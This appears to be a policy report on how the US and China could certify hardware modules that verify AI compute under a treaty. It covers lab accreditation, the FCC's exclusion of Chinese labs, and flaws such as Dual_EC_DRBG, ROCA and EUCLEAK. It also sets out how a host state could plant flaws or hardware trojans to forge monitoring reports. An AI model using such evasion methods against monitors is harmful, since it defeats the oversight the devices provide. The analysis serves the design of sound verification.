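DPLS Lab is still a useful example because it seems to serve both systems. Another promotional article, China.com's *依托智慧云测双资质闭环，实现商密硬件与应用一站式合规检测* (2026), reports that the State Cryptography Administration has approved the lab to test products against GM/T 0028 until September 2030. If so, the same engineers and equipment can satisfy both a Chinese government agency and an international industry body. Experience with the attacks used in one system's tests could also help the engineers with the other's.

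DPLS Lab's approval covers only smart cards and the small devices that store a user's keys, and only up to level 2. The sealed gateway is a much larger box with its own power supply and tamper sensors, and it would need tests closer to level 4. The lab would need a wider approval to issue a recognised Chinese test report on the gateway.

The first China.com article says companies can use "one evaluation" to meet both domestic and foreign requirements. But it acknowledges that a SESIP report cannot replace the tests China requires before a chip goes into cars sold there. The laboratory can reuse its measurements, but the certifiers in each system still decide separately what to accept. The second article advertises that DPLS Lab has qualified to handle secret military work. That may reassure Chinese customers, but an American agency would want to know who else in the laboratory could see the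 findings.

GlobalPlatform had a commercial reason to accept laboratories in Beijing, since Chinese companies make many of the cards and phones that its standards cover. Its members can also stop using a laboratory whose results are poor, but a government that relied on the same laboratory for treaty monitoring might not discover a false result for years. GlobalPlatform's accreditation is therefore good evidence that a Chinese laboratory can meet an international standard of competence, but much weaker evidence that the United States could trust that laboratory to test a gateway for Inner Mongolia.

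## Do the United States and China still accept each other's test laboratories?

The United States and China still accept each other's laboratories for ordinary electrical safety, since neither is known to have left the international systems for sharing test results. The United States has stopped recognising Chinese laboratories with significant state ownership for radio equipment approvals, and from 1 December 2028 it will recognise no laboratory in mainland China for them. China has barred its certifiers from using American inspectors for one kind of factory visit. None of these programmes tests whether the sealed gateway resists attack. But if the two governments won't trust each other's laboratories to test phones, they are unlikely to trust them to test treaty modules unless a treaty gives them new reasons to.

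### How a laboratory earns acceptance abroad

An accreditation body such as NVLAP checks laboratories, and accreditation bodies in other countries check NVLAP under an international arrangement. China's national accreditation service, CNAS, takes part, as do NVLAP and several other American bodies. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for decades. ILAC and its sister organisation for certification bodies agreed to merge into Global Accreditation Cooperation at the start of 2026. The new organisation now administers the arrangement, which still relies on peer assessment.

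In a peer assessment, assessors from other countries examine an accreditation body's files, interview its staff and watch it assess a laboratory. They check whether the body would notice an uncalibrated instrument or an untrained tester. If it passes, the other members treat the laboratories it accredits as being as competent as their own. The assessors return every few years.

Suppose a CNAS-accredited laboratory in Beijing freezes the gateway, drills into it and finds part of the key still in memory. Peer assessment gives an American official reason to believe that the instruments were accurate and the staff knew how to read the memory. It gives much less reason to believe that the laboratory would report the finding if a Chinese ministry asked it not to. Assessors look for conflicts of interest and could catch crude fraud, such as a result with no instrument record. But they see only a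 small sample of routine work, and nobody asks them to judge what a government might demand in secret. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, states in a footnote to *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) that accreditation bodies do not consider national security or other questions of trustworthiness.

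The IECEE, a scheme of the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies a similar method to electrical safety. A laboratory in Shenzhen could test the gateway for shock and fire risks against an international standard, and a Chinese member body would issue a certificate with the test report attached. An American certifier could then use the report instead of repeating the work, adding tests only where American requirements differ. American reports can also support an application for China's CCC mark. This works well for electrical safety because hardly anyone gains from an unsafe product, but a host state could gain a great deal from a faulty gateway.

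### What the FCC took from Chinese laboratories

A phone or wireless router needs FCC authorisation before it can be sold in the United States. A laboratory measures its radio emissions, and a separate certification body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the product. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in an April 2026 FCC statement that until 2015 the agency accepted these tests only from laboratories in the United States or in countries with a mutual recognition agreement. He blamed the end of that rule for the growth of testing in countries without an agreement. By the time of the October 2026 decision, laboratories in China did 82.3 per cent of the testing, according to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026). Laboratories in the United States did about 4 per cent.

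Even in those years, the United States relied on Chinese institutions for little more than measurements. According to Legal 500, the FCC never in practice recognised an accreditation body in a country without a reciprocal agreement. Mainland China had no such agreement, so every recognised laboratory there needed accreditation from a body based elsewhere. The certification bodies were also based outside mainland China. The FCC counted 23 in the United States and 16 in seven countries with agreements, though some could do part of their work elsewhere.

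### From competence to ownership

Until May 2025, the FCC judged laboratories mainly on technical competence. That month it voted four to none to exclude any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body if a "prohibited entity" controls it, directs it or owns at least 10 per cent of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled 'Bad Labs'* (2025). Prohibited entities include companies on several US security lists and governments that the United States classes as foreign adversaries, including China's. Laboratories must also report ownership stakes of 5 per cent or more.

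By April 2026 the FCC had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories, according to FCC (2026). One of them, the Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had argued that a state-owned laboratory that meets international standards poses no threat, as Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025) reports. But under the ownership rule, the FCC can remove a laboratory without showing that it falsified anything.

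Laboratories that Chinese state bodies share with Western companies have also lost US recognition or may lose it. In February 2026 the FCC withdrew recognition from TÜV Rheinland/CCIC and began proceedings against UL-CCIC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by 'Foreign Adversary'* (2026). On 13 November it removed the Shenzhen branch of SGS-CSTC. The Swiss testing company SGS owns 85 per cent of that venture through a Hong Kong subsidiary, which appoints seven of the ten directors and selects the general manager. A Chinese state-owned company holds the other 15 per cent. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that the FCC based its decision on the size of the stake, regardless of who ran the laboratory. A treaty laboratory owned equally by the two governments would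 fail the same test.

### The October 2026 decision

On 29 October 2026 the FCC added a limit based on location. From 1 December 2028 it will recognise only laboratories in the United States and in "reciprocal economies", which have a mutual recognition agreement or a comparable trade agreement with the United States. Mainland China does not qualify, but Hong Kong and Taiwan do, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026).

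The limit covers setting up tests, taking measurements, analysing them and writing the report. A company cannot avoid it by keeping its headquarters in Singapore and testing in Shenzhen. Under the draft order, even an employee working remotely from mainland China could not do these tasks, according to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes New Geographic Limits On Equipment Testing* (2026). Manufacturers may still use Chinese laboratories for preliminary tests that they do not submit to the FCC. Products approved before the deadline remain approved.

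The FCC's reasons were lack of reciprocity, weak oversight and dependence on one country. It can legally compel a laboratory in Texas to answer questions, and it can rely on agreements in Germany or Japan, but it has neither option in mainland China. Carr also warned that laboratories see confidential product details months before launch and could steal intellectual property or approve insecure equipment, according to The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*. A treaty could address the oversight objection by giving American officials the right to question a Chinese laboratory's staff and inspect its records. Carr's concern about theft would be harder to address because a laboratory has to examine a product closely to test it.

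Press reports of the vote mention no dissent among the commissioners. A year earlier, six industry groups had objected to excluding laboratories based only on their location. They warned that such exclusions would reduce testing capacity and invite restrictions on American companies abroad, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Don't Ban Test Labs in China, Tech Industry Says* (2025).

China's Ministry of Commerce demanded on 30 October that the United States revoke the decision, and threatened further measures. According to Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs*, the ministry also claimed that it had proposed talks on a bilateral recognition agreement several times and met an "extremely passive and negative attitude". Carr had said that the countries without agreements refused any reciprocal deal. The ministry's reported remarks include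 no dates or draft texts, so it is hard to tell which side refused.

The new location limit might not apply to the sealed gateway. If the gateway has no radio, its supplier could probably use a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, which does not require an FCC-recognised laboratory. But the FCC is now asking whether to extend the limit to these declarations.

### China's measures of August 2026

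China had already retaliated against earlier FCC measures. On 5 August 2026, its certification regulator suspended US-based certification bodies from carrying out follow-up factory inspections for CCC marks, according to Xinhua's *China suspends CCC follow-up inspections by U.S.-based certification bodies* (2026). Chinese certifiers had been hiring these bodies to visit factories whose products were already certified. The suspension therefore does not halt all CCC audits in the United States, and as reported it does not stop Chinese inspectors from making the follow-up visits themselves.

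Commentary in a Shenzhen Commerce Bureau bulletin calls the suspension a matching response to FCC restrictions, including those on Chinese certification bodies. It adds that American inspectors could use site visits to collect sensitive data about Chinese inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. That concern is much like Carr's fear about Chinese laboratories. The commentary is not the regulator's own explanation. Retaliation seems the more convincing motive, because US-based inspectors would presumably visit mostly American factories.

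On the same day, the Ministry of Commerce banned everyone in China from dealing with Compliance Testing LLC, an American company it accused of supporting the FCC's actions, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). It imposed similar bans on six other organisations over American sanctions related to Xinjiang. Some of these organisations trace the origin of goods with DNA tags or isotope tests. The order did not identify a particular audit, test or report as the offence, according to Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers* (2026). China could use the same power against an American laboratory that failed a Chinese gateway, unless the treaty protected the laboratory's work.

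### Testing AI chips for one government

Since January 2026, an American export rule has required independent testing of some AI chips before they go to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, now reviews applications case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which it previously presumed it would refuse. Applicants must certify that "a qualified third-party testing lab" in the United States will confirm the chip's capabilities, according to Mondaq (2026).

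The applicant must declare the chip's total processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip, and peak power. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is roughly 15,800. A laboratory can check such a figure by timing known calculations.

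These tests help the United States decide whether a chip is too powerful to export. A Chinese buyer might care more about whether the chip contains a hidden shutdown command, which measuring its speed would not reveal. The applicant submits its certification to the American government, and China has no part under the rule in choosing the laboratory or setting the tests. A laboratory also cannot check every condition in the rule. For example, the total processing performance exported to China and Macau must stay below half of what the supplier has shipped to American customers, which can be checked only from sales records.

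Still, the rule means that chips bound for China already stop at an independent laboratory. If a treaty put modules on those chips, the laboratory would be a convenient place to check individual units, provided Chinese observers could attend.

### What the leaders and the AI dialogue said

Reports of the AI dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting do not mention recognising laboratories or certifying verification hardware. The planned talks on sharing ways to test advanced AI systems come closest to these subjects, but they could produce common tests for dangerous model behaviour without any agreement on who may drill into a gateway.

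Laboratories were still a diplomatic issue. The FCC voted shortly before a planned Trump–Xi meeting (The Star, *US bans Chinese labs from testing electronics ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026), and China's Ministry of Commerce accused the FCC of violating a consensus between the two leaders. The ministry also said it remained open to consultations, so the subject could return in trade talks even if the two governments never discuss it in the AI dialogue.

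### What survives, and whether an exemption needs new law

| Form of recognition | Position in late November 2026 | Use to a gateway supplier |
|---|---|---|
| International accreditation arrangement | No known withdrawal by either country | Evidence that a laboratory is competent |
| IECEE reports | No known withdrawal by either country | Electrical-safety tests that need little repetition |
| FCC recognition of mainland laboratories | Ends on 1 December 2028, or already over where the ownership rule applies | Radio tests, if the gateway has a radio |
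| FCC recognition of Hong Kong laboratories | Continues, subject to the ownership rule | Radio tests |
| CCC follow-up inspections by US-based bodies | Suspended | None for now |

A treaty could create its own certification scheme for modules alongside these programmes. It would need an exemption only if one of them also covered a module or the laboratory testing it.

The FCC can change its ownership and location limits without Congress because they are regulations. A recognition agreement with China might also satisfy the location rule, since the FCC's engineering office can update the list of reciprocal economies in consultation with the US Trade Representative. But the definition of a reciprocal economy covers its whole territory, so an agreement limited to modules might either fail to qualify China or also let laboratories there test phones again. A specific exemption would be safer,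 although the draft of the October order declined to grant waivers to particular laboratories, according to Legal 500's *FCC To Vote On Limiting Equipment Authorization Testing To The US* (2026).

Congress would have to act if the module itself were on the FCC's list of equipment that threatens national security, as a Huawei gateway might be. The Secure Equipment Act bars the FCC from authorising such equipment, and the FCC cannot waive a statute. The government would probably also need legislation to make private data centres install gateways.

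China's regulator could lift the CCC suspension with another administrative decision, and the State Cryptography Administration could approve a treaty laboratory under its existing rules. A treaty that overrode the Cryptography Law or the law on state secrets would need ratification by the standing committee of China's legislature, which could approve the treaty and the exemption together.

Regulators can easily withdraw exemptions that they can grant without new laws. China's August measures took effect on the day it announced them, and the FCC stopped accepting new SGS-CSTC measurements on the day of its order. The treaty should therefore commit both states to recognise approved module laboratories for a fixed period, and to give notice and reasons before ending recognition. They could begin by accepting only each other's test data, as the FCC does in the first phase of some recognition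 agreements, while each state continued to issue its own certificates.

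## What can a certificate not prove to a state that suspects the manufacturer?

Even if the United States and China recognised each other's laboratories and both accepted the sealed gateway's certificate, the verifying state could still suspect that the manufacturer, or its government, had planted a flaw where the laboratory was unlikely to find it. The flaw could be in the standard the gateway follows, in its design, or in a single batch from the factory. Whoever planted the flaw knows where it is, but a laboratory has to search for it in a few samples and in limited time.

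Patel (2026) stresses in *SoK*, from experience as a Common Criteria evaluator, that a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration and does not mean the product has no vulnerabilities.

### A flaw in the standard

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating a long stream of random numbers from a little unpredictable data. NIST published it as a standard in 2006, and a module that used it could pass FIPS 140-2 validation. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the method's two fixed constants could know a hidden relationship between them and use it to predict later numbers from a short stretch of output. NIST dropped the method in 2014, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents renewed the suspicion that the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened it. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency knew the relationship.

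A laboratory could have tested a Dual_EC_DRBG module perfectly without learning whether anyone knew the secret relationship between the algorithm's constants, because every output would have matched the known answer. If the sealed gateway used such a generator to make its signing key, the certificate would be accurate, but anyone who knew the relationship might still be able to work out the key.

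Random number generators are hard to evaluate even when nobody is cheating. According to Patel, the physical source of randomness often sits in a chip component licensed from another company. The product's maker is unable to document that source, and the chip supplier refuses to do so. Firmware on finished products often cannot output the raw data that evaluators need.

The two states could avoid relying on one party's numbers. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol for the random values in their gateway. Each state's device picks a number and commits to it, for instance by sending a hash that fixes the choice without revealing it. Both devices then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, so neither state can steer the result. The states could choose the constants in a standard the same way. The protocol would not work for a secret signing key, because it reveals the result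 to both devices. For the key, the gateway could instead mix the outputs of two random-number chips, one from each side, inside the enclosure.

### Flaws that the evaluators missed

The next two cases concern chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer whose products go into passports, bank cards and computers. The first flaw, known as ROCA, was in a software library that generated keys. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reports that devices containing the library had FIPS 140-2 validations and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. The keys had a hidden structure that let an attacker compute the private key from the public one without touching the device. For one common key length, this cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing.

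Researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, the company Enigma Bridge and Ca' Foscari University in Venice found the flaw in January 2017. They were studying the statistics of large numbers of smart-card keys and did not take any chip apart. Their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, dates the faulty code to 2012 at the latest, so the code had been in certified products for about five years.

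If the gateway had a flaw like this, the host could compute the signing key and forge reports while the enclosure stayed intact. The gateway would still pass all 36 drilling trials, because they test whether an intruder can read the key from memory.

The second flaw lasted longer and went undetected through stricter evaluations. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024), of the French security company NinjaLab, showed that the time Infineon chips spent on one step of signing depended on a secret number. An attacker who had the device for a few minutes could take measurements and later work out the signing key. Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the affected chips and code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for one group of chips and at AVA_VAN.5, the gateway's target level, for the rest.

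Evaluators can build on earlier results when a product changes, so these were probably not 80 fresh searches. Even so, many competent people had reason to look for this kind of leak and missed it. Roche's project took two years, and he thinks the equipment need not have cost more than about €10,000. A state that wanted to forge gateway reports could easily spend more.

Infineon had tested a patch by July 2024, three months after Roche reported the flaw. Germany's BSI later issued new certificates for three Infineon products with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI also said some products could be updated, while others might need "risk management". If a treaty gateway couldn't be updated, risk management would mean deciding whether to keep trusting its reports.

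Neither discoverer suggests that anyone planted these flaws. But if accidental flaws can last that long, so could a deliberate one, especially if whoever planted it knew which tests the laboratory would run.

Certification has some value against flaws in general. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched Common Criteria certificates to a public vulnerability database and found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. But this is a correlation among commercial products, and it is little evidence about a product whose maker is working against the evaluator.

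Having several suppliers would not necessarily help either. *Chain of trust* (2024) found that more than 10 per cent of products certified under the Common Criteria relied on the security functions of a dozen chips. Five companies could build five different gateways to the open specification but use the same security chip, so a flaw in that chip would affect all five gateways. The specification could limit how many suppliers use the same chip, or at least require suppliers to disclose which chip they use.

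Outside researchers found both Infineon flaws, which is a good reason to let them examine treaty modules. Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack. Publishing every gateway's public key would also help, since researchers found ROCA by studying large numbers of keys.

### The same problem in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem decades earlier. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A radiation detector could help, but the full reading would also reveal how the host built the weapon. Researchers therefore developed the information barrier, a set of electronics that analyses the reading and displays only a yes or a no.

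In this field, authentication means the inspector's assurance that the device is genuine and reports truthfully. Certification here is the host's assurance that the device is safe and keeps everything except its answer secret. The two goals conflict. If the host is alone with the device before the measurement, it could alter the device. After the measurement, the host won't let the inspector take the device away, because it might still hold traces of the secret. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle.

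In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, engineers from a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them jointly built a prototype barrier with a gamma-ray detector, deliberately simple electronics, and a green or red light to show the result. In an exercise, Norway played the nuclear host and Britain the inspector, with a radioactive source in place of a warhead. The partners reported to the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that two such states could do this work together while managing the risk of spreading weapons secrets. Authentication remained unfinished, because although joint design gave both sides good reason to trust the drawings, the inspector still needed to know that the device in the room matched them.

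Cankaya reports in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that after three decades, researchers had not produced mutually trusted electronics for nuclear verification beyond extremely simple chips. The paper quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, at Princeton, built an information barrier for warhead inspections using a processor from the 1970s. The processor is simple enough to examine closely, and its makers could hardly have planned a flaw for a future inspection. The gateway can't use such an old processor, because hashing a 100-gigabit link takes modern chips. But the gateway is easier to check than a warhead detector, because anyone with a copy of the traffic can calculate exactly what the hashes should be. The low-trust designs rely on a second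 device to make this check.

### What random inspection can catch

If only some of the gateways have the flaw, inspectors can compare a random sample with the certified design. If they examine each gateway with probability *p*, and *n* gateways are flawed, the chance of examining at least one flawed gateway is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for random challenges to a host's hashes.

Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices are bad, the sample has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Their footnote gives the formula for this chance but mislabels it as the chance of including none, which is actually 37 per cent.

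Inspectors also have to recognise a bad device when they examine it. If they do so with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. For the same 1,000 bad devices, a detection probability of 0.1 reduces that chance from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

| Bad units | Chance of examining at least one (*p* = 0.001) | Chance of recognising at least one (*d* = 0.1) |
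|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

The number of compromised units a cheater needs depends on its goal. Aarne and Petrie think that evading limits on AI development would take many compromised chips, while smuggling out one powerful model might take only one compromised device. Their sampling rate suits a processor attached to every AI chip, because a factory would make these in very large numbers. Gateways would be much rarer, and one compromised gateway might be enough to hide a whole cluster's traffic.

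Suppose a factory makes 2,000 gateways and ten of them are bad. Inspectors who opened one in every 1,000 would examine about two. They would have to open about 520, or 26 per cent of the output, to have a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one bad gateway. If they recognised a bad gateway only one time in ten, opening all 2,000 would leave none to install and still give them only a 65 per cent chance of recognising at least one.

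These figures also assume that each inspection is a separate chance to notice the flaw. But a microscope that cannot show a certain kind of alteration in one unit won't show it in the next. If *d* = 0.1 means a 10 per cent chance that the method can reveal the flaw at all, no amount of sampling can raise the overall chance of detection above 10 per cent. With 1,000 bad devices and an inspection rate of one in 1,000, the chance is about 6 per cent. If the flaw is in the certified design itself, every unit matches the design, so comparing them will not reveal the flaw.

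A modest chance of discovery may still deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret. Cankaya applies a rule from cryptography under which cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. With a 63 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be more than about 1.6 times the gain, and with a 10 per cent chance, more than ten times. A host that could plausibly blame a factory error would lose less, so the treaty would need an agreed procedure for deciding whether an odd unit resulted from an accident or an attack.

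### Watching the factory

Foreign observers could try to stop bad units from being made. Aarne and Petrie want observers and independent tests, and they also want each machine in the factory to need an international body's permission before it can produce a different chip design. Cameras would run continuously, and a random draw would decide which test facility receives each processor. Tamper-evident packaging would protect the parts between factories. Intelligence agencies would earn rewards for breaking into the process during authorised exercises.

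To get a bad batch past these checks, an attacker would have to alter several machines unnoticed, rig the random draw, control the right test facility, and hope that the final sampling missed the bad units. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version would probably make production harder to attack than other parts of the system. That seems right for a factory where both sides can watch the whole process.

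The gateway would be harder to cover, because its builder would buy many parts from suppliers. Cankaya notes that a network tap needs a sophisticated signal processor even to turn light into bits. If that processor comes from an ordinary commercial production line, observers at the gateway's assembly plant cannot tell what is inside it.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique protects chip production well enough. They propose several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, and neutral third parties to get around the industry's secrecy. For the gateway, checks could start with the signing chip and hashing engine and be lighter for the power supply. Oversight of production starts too late to catch a flaw in the design or the standard, because the factory would faithfully reproduce it.

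### Choosing and dismantling the samples

If the manufacturer picked the samples, the sampling formula would be invalid. If the verifying state picked which gateways went where, the host could fear that the verifying state was sending compromised ones to its data centres. The two states can solve both problems by generating a shared random number once a batch is finished and its serial numbers are fixed. The number decides which gateways go to the laboratory and which go to each site. Observers from both sides then have to stay with the units until they arrive, or someone could swap them after the draw.

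Random choice protects against a rigged sample, but it does not help the inspectors recognise a flaw. To find flaws, Aarne and Petrie would feed the sampled devices many unusual inputs, test whether they disable themselves when tampered with, and photograph the chips' internal structure in great detail. They would save the most expensive imaging for a smaller random subset.

Imaging could catch an extra chip, a missing sensor or a changed circuit. Cankaya mentions a subtler attack, which researchers have already demonstrated, that changes only the small quantities of added material that control how a transistor behaves. The circuit layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope can hardly show the difference. *d* could therefore be close to 1 for crude alterations and close to 0 for this one. Averaging the two would be misleading, since a capable state would choose the alteration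 that inspectors are worst at finding.

Inspectors would ideally also open gateways that had been in service, to see whether anyone had tampered with them since installation. But a used gateway has handled readable customer traffic, so the host would have the same objection as the owner of a warhead. Inspectors might have to dismantle the gateway at the host's site, with both sides watching and the memory wiped first. Wiping the memory could remove evidence of altered firmware, so before the wipe the gateway should compute a hash of its firmware that both sides can record.

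### Two processors that must agree

Pairing processors from the two blocs, as Aarne and Petrie propose, can expose a flaw that inspectors can't see. If the American processor in a gateway skipped certain packets, its results would differ from the Chinese processor's, so neither side would need to find the flaw in the other's chip. Countries outside both blocs could trust the pair too, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

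Comparing two processors' outputs doesn't reveal a flaw that both share. If the specification had included Dual_EC_DRBG with the same starting data, two processors that followed it correctly would have produced identical numbers that a third party could predict. Two processors that used the same signing library could both have had the EUCLEAK flaw. The processors would therefore need separately written code and different chip suppliers, in addition to coming from different countries.

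Pairing also protects the accuracy of the reports better than it protects the host's secrets. A processor can give the correct answer and still leak data through the timing of its messages or small changes in the light it sends. Cankaya describes another leak, where a processor deliberately gives a wrong answer. The comparison blocks the answer, but the other side still learns one bit from the failure, such as whether the data contained a certain word. The treaty would have to set how many such failures can occur before an investigation starts.

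The comparison is also only as secure as the enclosure around it. As an alternative to nested enclosures, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would then want to make enclosures that the other can't break. They would not do the same for the processor, because of the risk of remote shutdown.

### Designs that need no shared chip

In a working paper published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises the field to give much lower priority to making processors that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya assumes that a state should distrust any digital chip it did not make at home, even after inspecting it. Each side would rely only on its own chips and check what the other side's chips send.

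For the hashes leaving a data centre in Inner Mongolia, the process would work like this:

1. A tap that the United States trusts hashes the traffic and sends the hashes out as light through an optical fibre.
2. A splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives China a copy. China recomputes the hashes and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
3. A Chinese device converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, and sends it on at a different time. This removes any message hidden in the timing or the light.
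4. A second splitter returns a copy to the American side, which confirms that the Chinese device did not alter the hashes.

Rerunning a sample of the declared AI work is more complicated. Three groups of computers would sit in a sealed room in the host's data centre, one trusted by the host, one by the verifying state and one by a third party. Each would rerun the same work, and the verdict would leave the room only if all three agreed. The verifying state could even use ordinary AI chips that it does not trust. Its own small, simple processor would give such a chip the inputs but withhold the result the host had claimed, so that a compromised chip could not simply repeat it.

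Under this arrangement, the host gains nothing from a flaw in its own chips unless the verifying state's equipment fails in the same way at the same time. This gives much stronger protection than trusting one sealed box, including against planted flaws that no laboratory has discovered. It could still fail if a bad standard led both sides to use the same broken hash function, because both sides' devices would compute the same hashes and the host could produce false data to match them.

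The claim that nobody needs a mutually trusted chip seems justified in theory, but both states still have to trust other things. They have to inspect the splitters and the one-way links. Glass is much easier to check than a processor, and either side could remove a suspect splitter and take it to a laboratory. Both states also have to monitor who enters the building, check the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals, and look for unlisted cables, which would bypass the taps as easily as they would bypass the sealed gateway.

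Each state also needs processors it can trust on its own. Cankaya acknowledges that securing a supply chain well enough for one country's security agencies can take years and expensive infrastructure. Third countries might have to borrow one bloc's equipment. The three groups of computers must differ enough in hardware and software that a single attack does not defeat them all. An attacker can practise on copies in private.

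Much of this is untested. The working paper is a draft open to correction by experts, and it does not settle where the verifying state's receiving equipment should sit or how to secure the link to it. According to Cankaya, nobody has built the packet-cleaning part of the gateway in fixed circuits, which a treaty would probably need. The most advanced version so far is a reprogrammed commercial network switch. The sealed gateway would depend more on its certificate but would need less equipment and fewer guards.

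### What certification would still do

In low-trust designs, the purpose of certification would change to checking that two independently built taps group packets in the same way and compute exactly the same hashes. Otherwise, taps that no one had tampered with would constantly raise alarms. A laboratory in either country can test whether they match by feeding both the same traffic, and a wrong certificate would soon show up as a mismatch once the taps were in use.

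The host would also want certification in the nuclear sense. Before letting a rival's equipment into its data centre, it would need assurance that the equipment will not catch fire, interrupt customers' traffic or emit signals beyond the agreed ones. The host's own laboratory could test for most of these problems, and the verifying state would not have to accept the results as evidence that the tap's reports are accurate. Laboratories could also measure how often equipment produces conflicting reports by accident, so that both governments would know what rate to expect before accusing anyone.

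The United States and China would no longer have to accept each other's findings that a digital chip resists attack, including AVA_VAN.5 evaluations. An American tap could have a FIPS 140-3 validation and a Chinese one a commercial cryptography certificate, each to reassure its own government. Joint inspection of chip factories would be an extra precaution at most. Checks on individual splitters and one-way links would still matter, because both sides depend on the particular pieces of glass installed at each site.

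This relief applies mainly to modules on network links. A guarantee processor sealed in with an AI chip reads data that never reach the network, and the verifying state cannot place a fibre splitter on every connection inside the enclosure. For these modules, the states would still need paired processors, supervised factories and a shared enclosure whose resistance to attack both accept.

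## Who could certify modules for both sides?

The sealed gateway needs a certifier that both governments trust. They could accept each other's certificates, require two certificates for every design, set up joint laboratories, create a treaty organisation, or leave the work to a third country. Nobody is known to have tried any of these for AI verification modules, so the comparison below is inferred from how other schemes work. For a treaty between two states, joint laboratories that report to two national certification bodies look like the best choice, because both governments would have the same evidence and neither would have to accept the other's decision.

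### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who accredits the laboratory | Who pays | Who sees the source code and chip layout | Who can veto a design | If verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state recognises the other's certificate | The state that certifies | The supplier, once | One state's laboratory and certifier | Neither state, unless it stops recognising certificates | There is normally only one verdict |
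| Every design needs both national certificates | Each state, for its own laboratories | The supplier, twice | Both states' laboratories, separately | Either state | Nobody may install the design |
| Joint laboratories report to two national bodies | Both states | The supplier pays for tests, and the states split the fixed costs | Engineers from both states, together | Either state, giving reasons based on the shared report | The laboratory repeats the disputed test while both sides watch |
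| A treaty organisation certifies | The organisation | Member states, perhaps with help from fees | The organisation's staff and the laboratories it picks | Whoever the voting rules allow | The organisation sends units to another laboratory |
| A third country certifies | The third country | The supplier or the two treaty states | The third country's laboratory and certifier | Neither state, once both have accepted the country | An appeal panel decides |

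Accepting each other's certificates would be the cheapest arrangement, but if a Chinese body certified the gateway, the United States would be relying on that body to vouch for a device that monitors Chinese data centres. The treaty could instead require the verifying state's certificate, so that a gateway going to Inner Mongolia would need an American certificate. That would ease American fears of false reports, but China would have to install a device that only American engineers had checked for leaks and hidden shutdown commands.

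If every design needs a certificate from both an American and a Chinese laboratory, each government relies only on its own laboratory. The supplier has to pay for two evaluations and show its source code to both laboratories, and either government could stall a foreign product to help its own companies. A government could also tell its laboratory to certify a module despite finding a flaw, then give the flaw to its intelligence service. Suppose each laboratory has a 70 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. If they search independently and report honestly, the flaw has a 9 per cent chance of getting past both. If one laboratory conceals what it finds, the other government has a 30 per cent chance of missing the flaw.

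In a joint laboratory, engineers from both countries would watch the same drill and read the same instruments, which would make findings much harder to hide. An observer could still notice something odd in the source code, keep quiet and report it at home. Each national body would continue to issue certificates under its own law, so the two systems would not have to merge. The laboratory would need exemptions from both countries' current restrictions on foreign testing.

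A treaty organisation could issue a single certificate, but if it had only two members, it would deadlock whenever they disagreed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a wider coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of AI training runs. Other members of such a coalition could supply money, staff and deciding votes. However, neither leading state seems likely to accept being outvoted about a device in its own data centres.

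A third country could probably start sooner. Singapore, for example, has already issued a Common Criteria certificate that includes AVA_VAN.5. But both treaty states would have strong reasons to spy on the laboratory or pressure its government, and a small country might struggle to resist.

### How chemical-weapons inspectors use national laboratories

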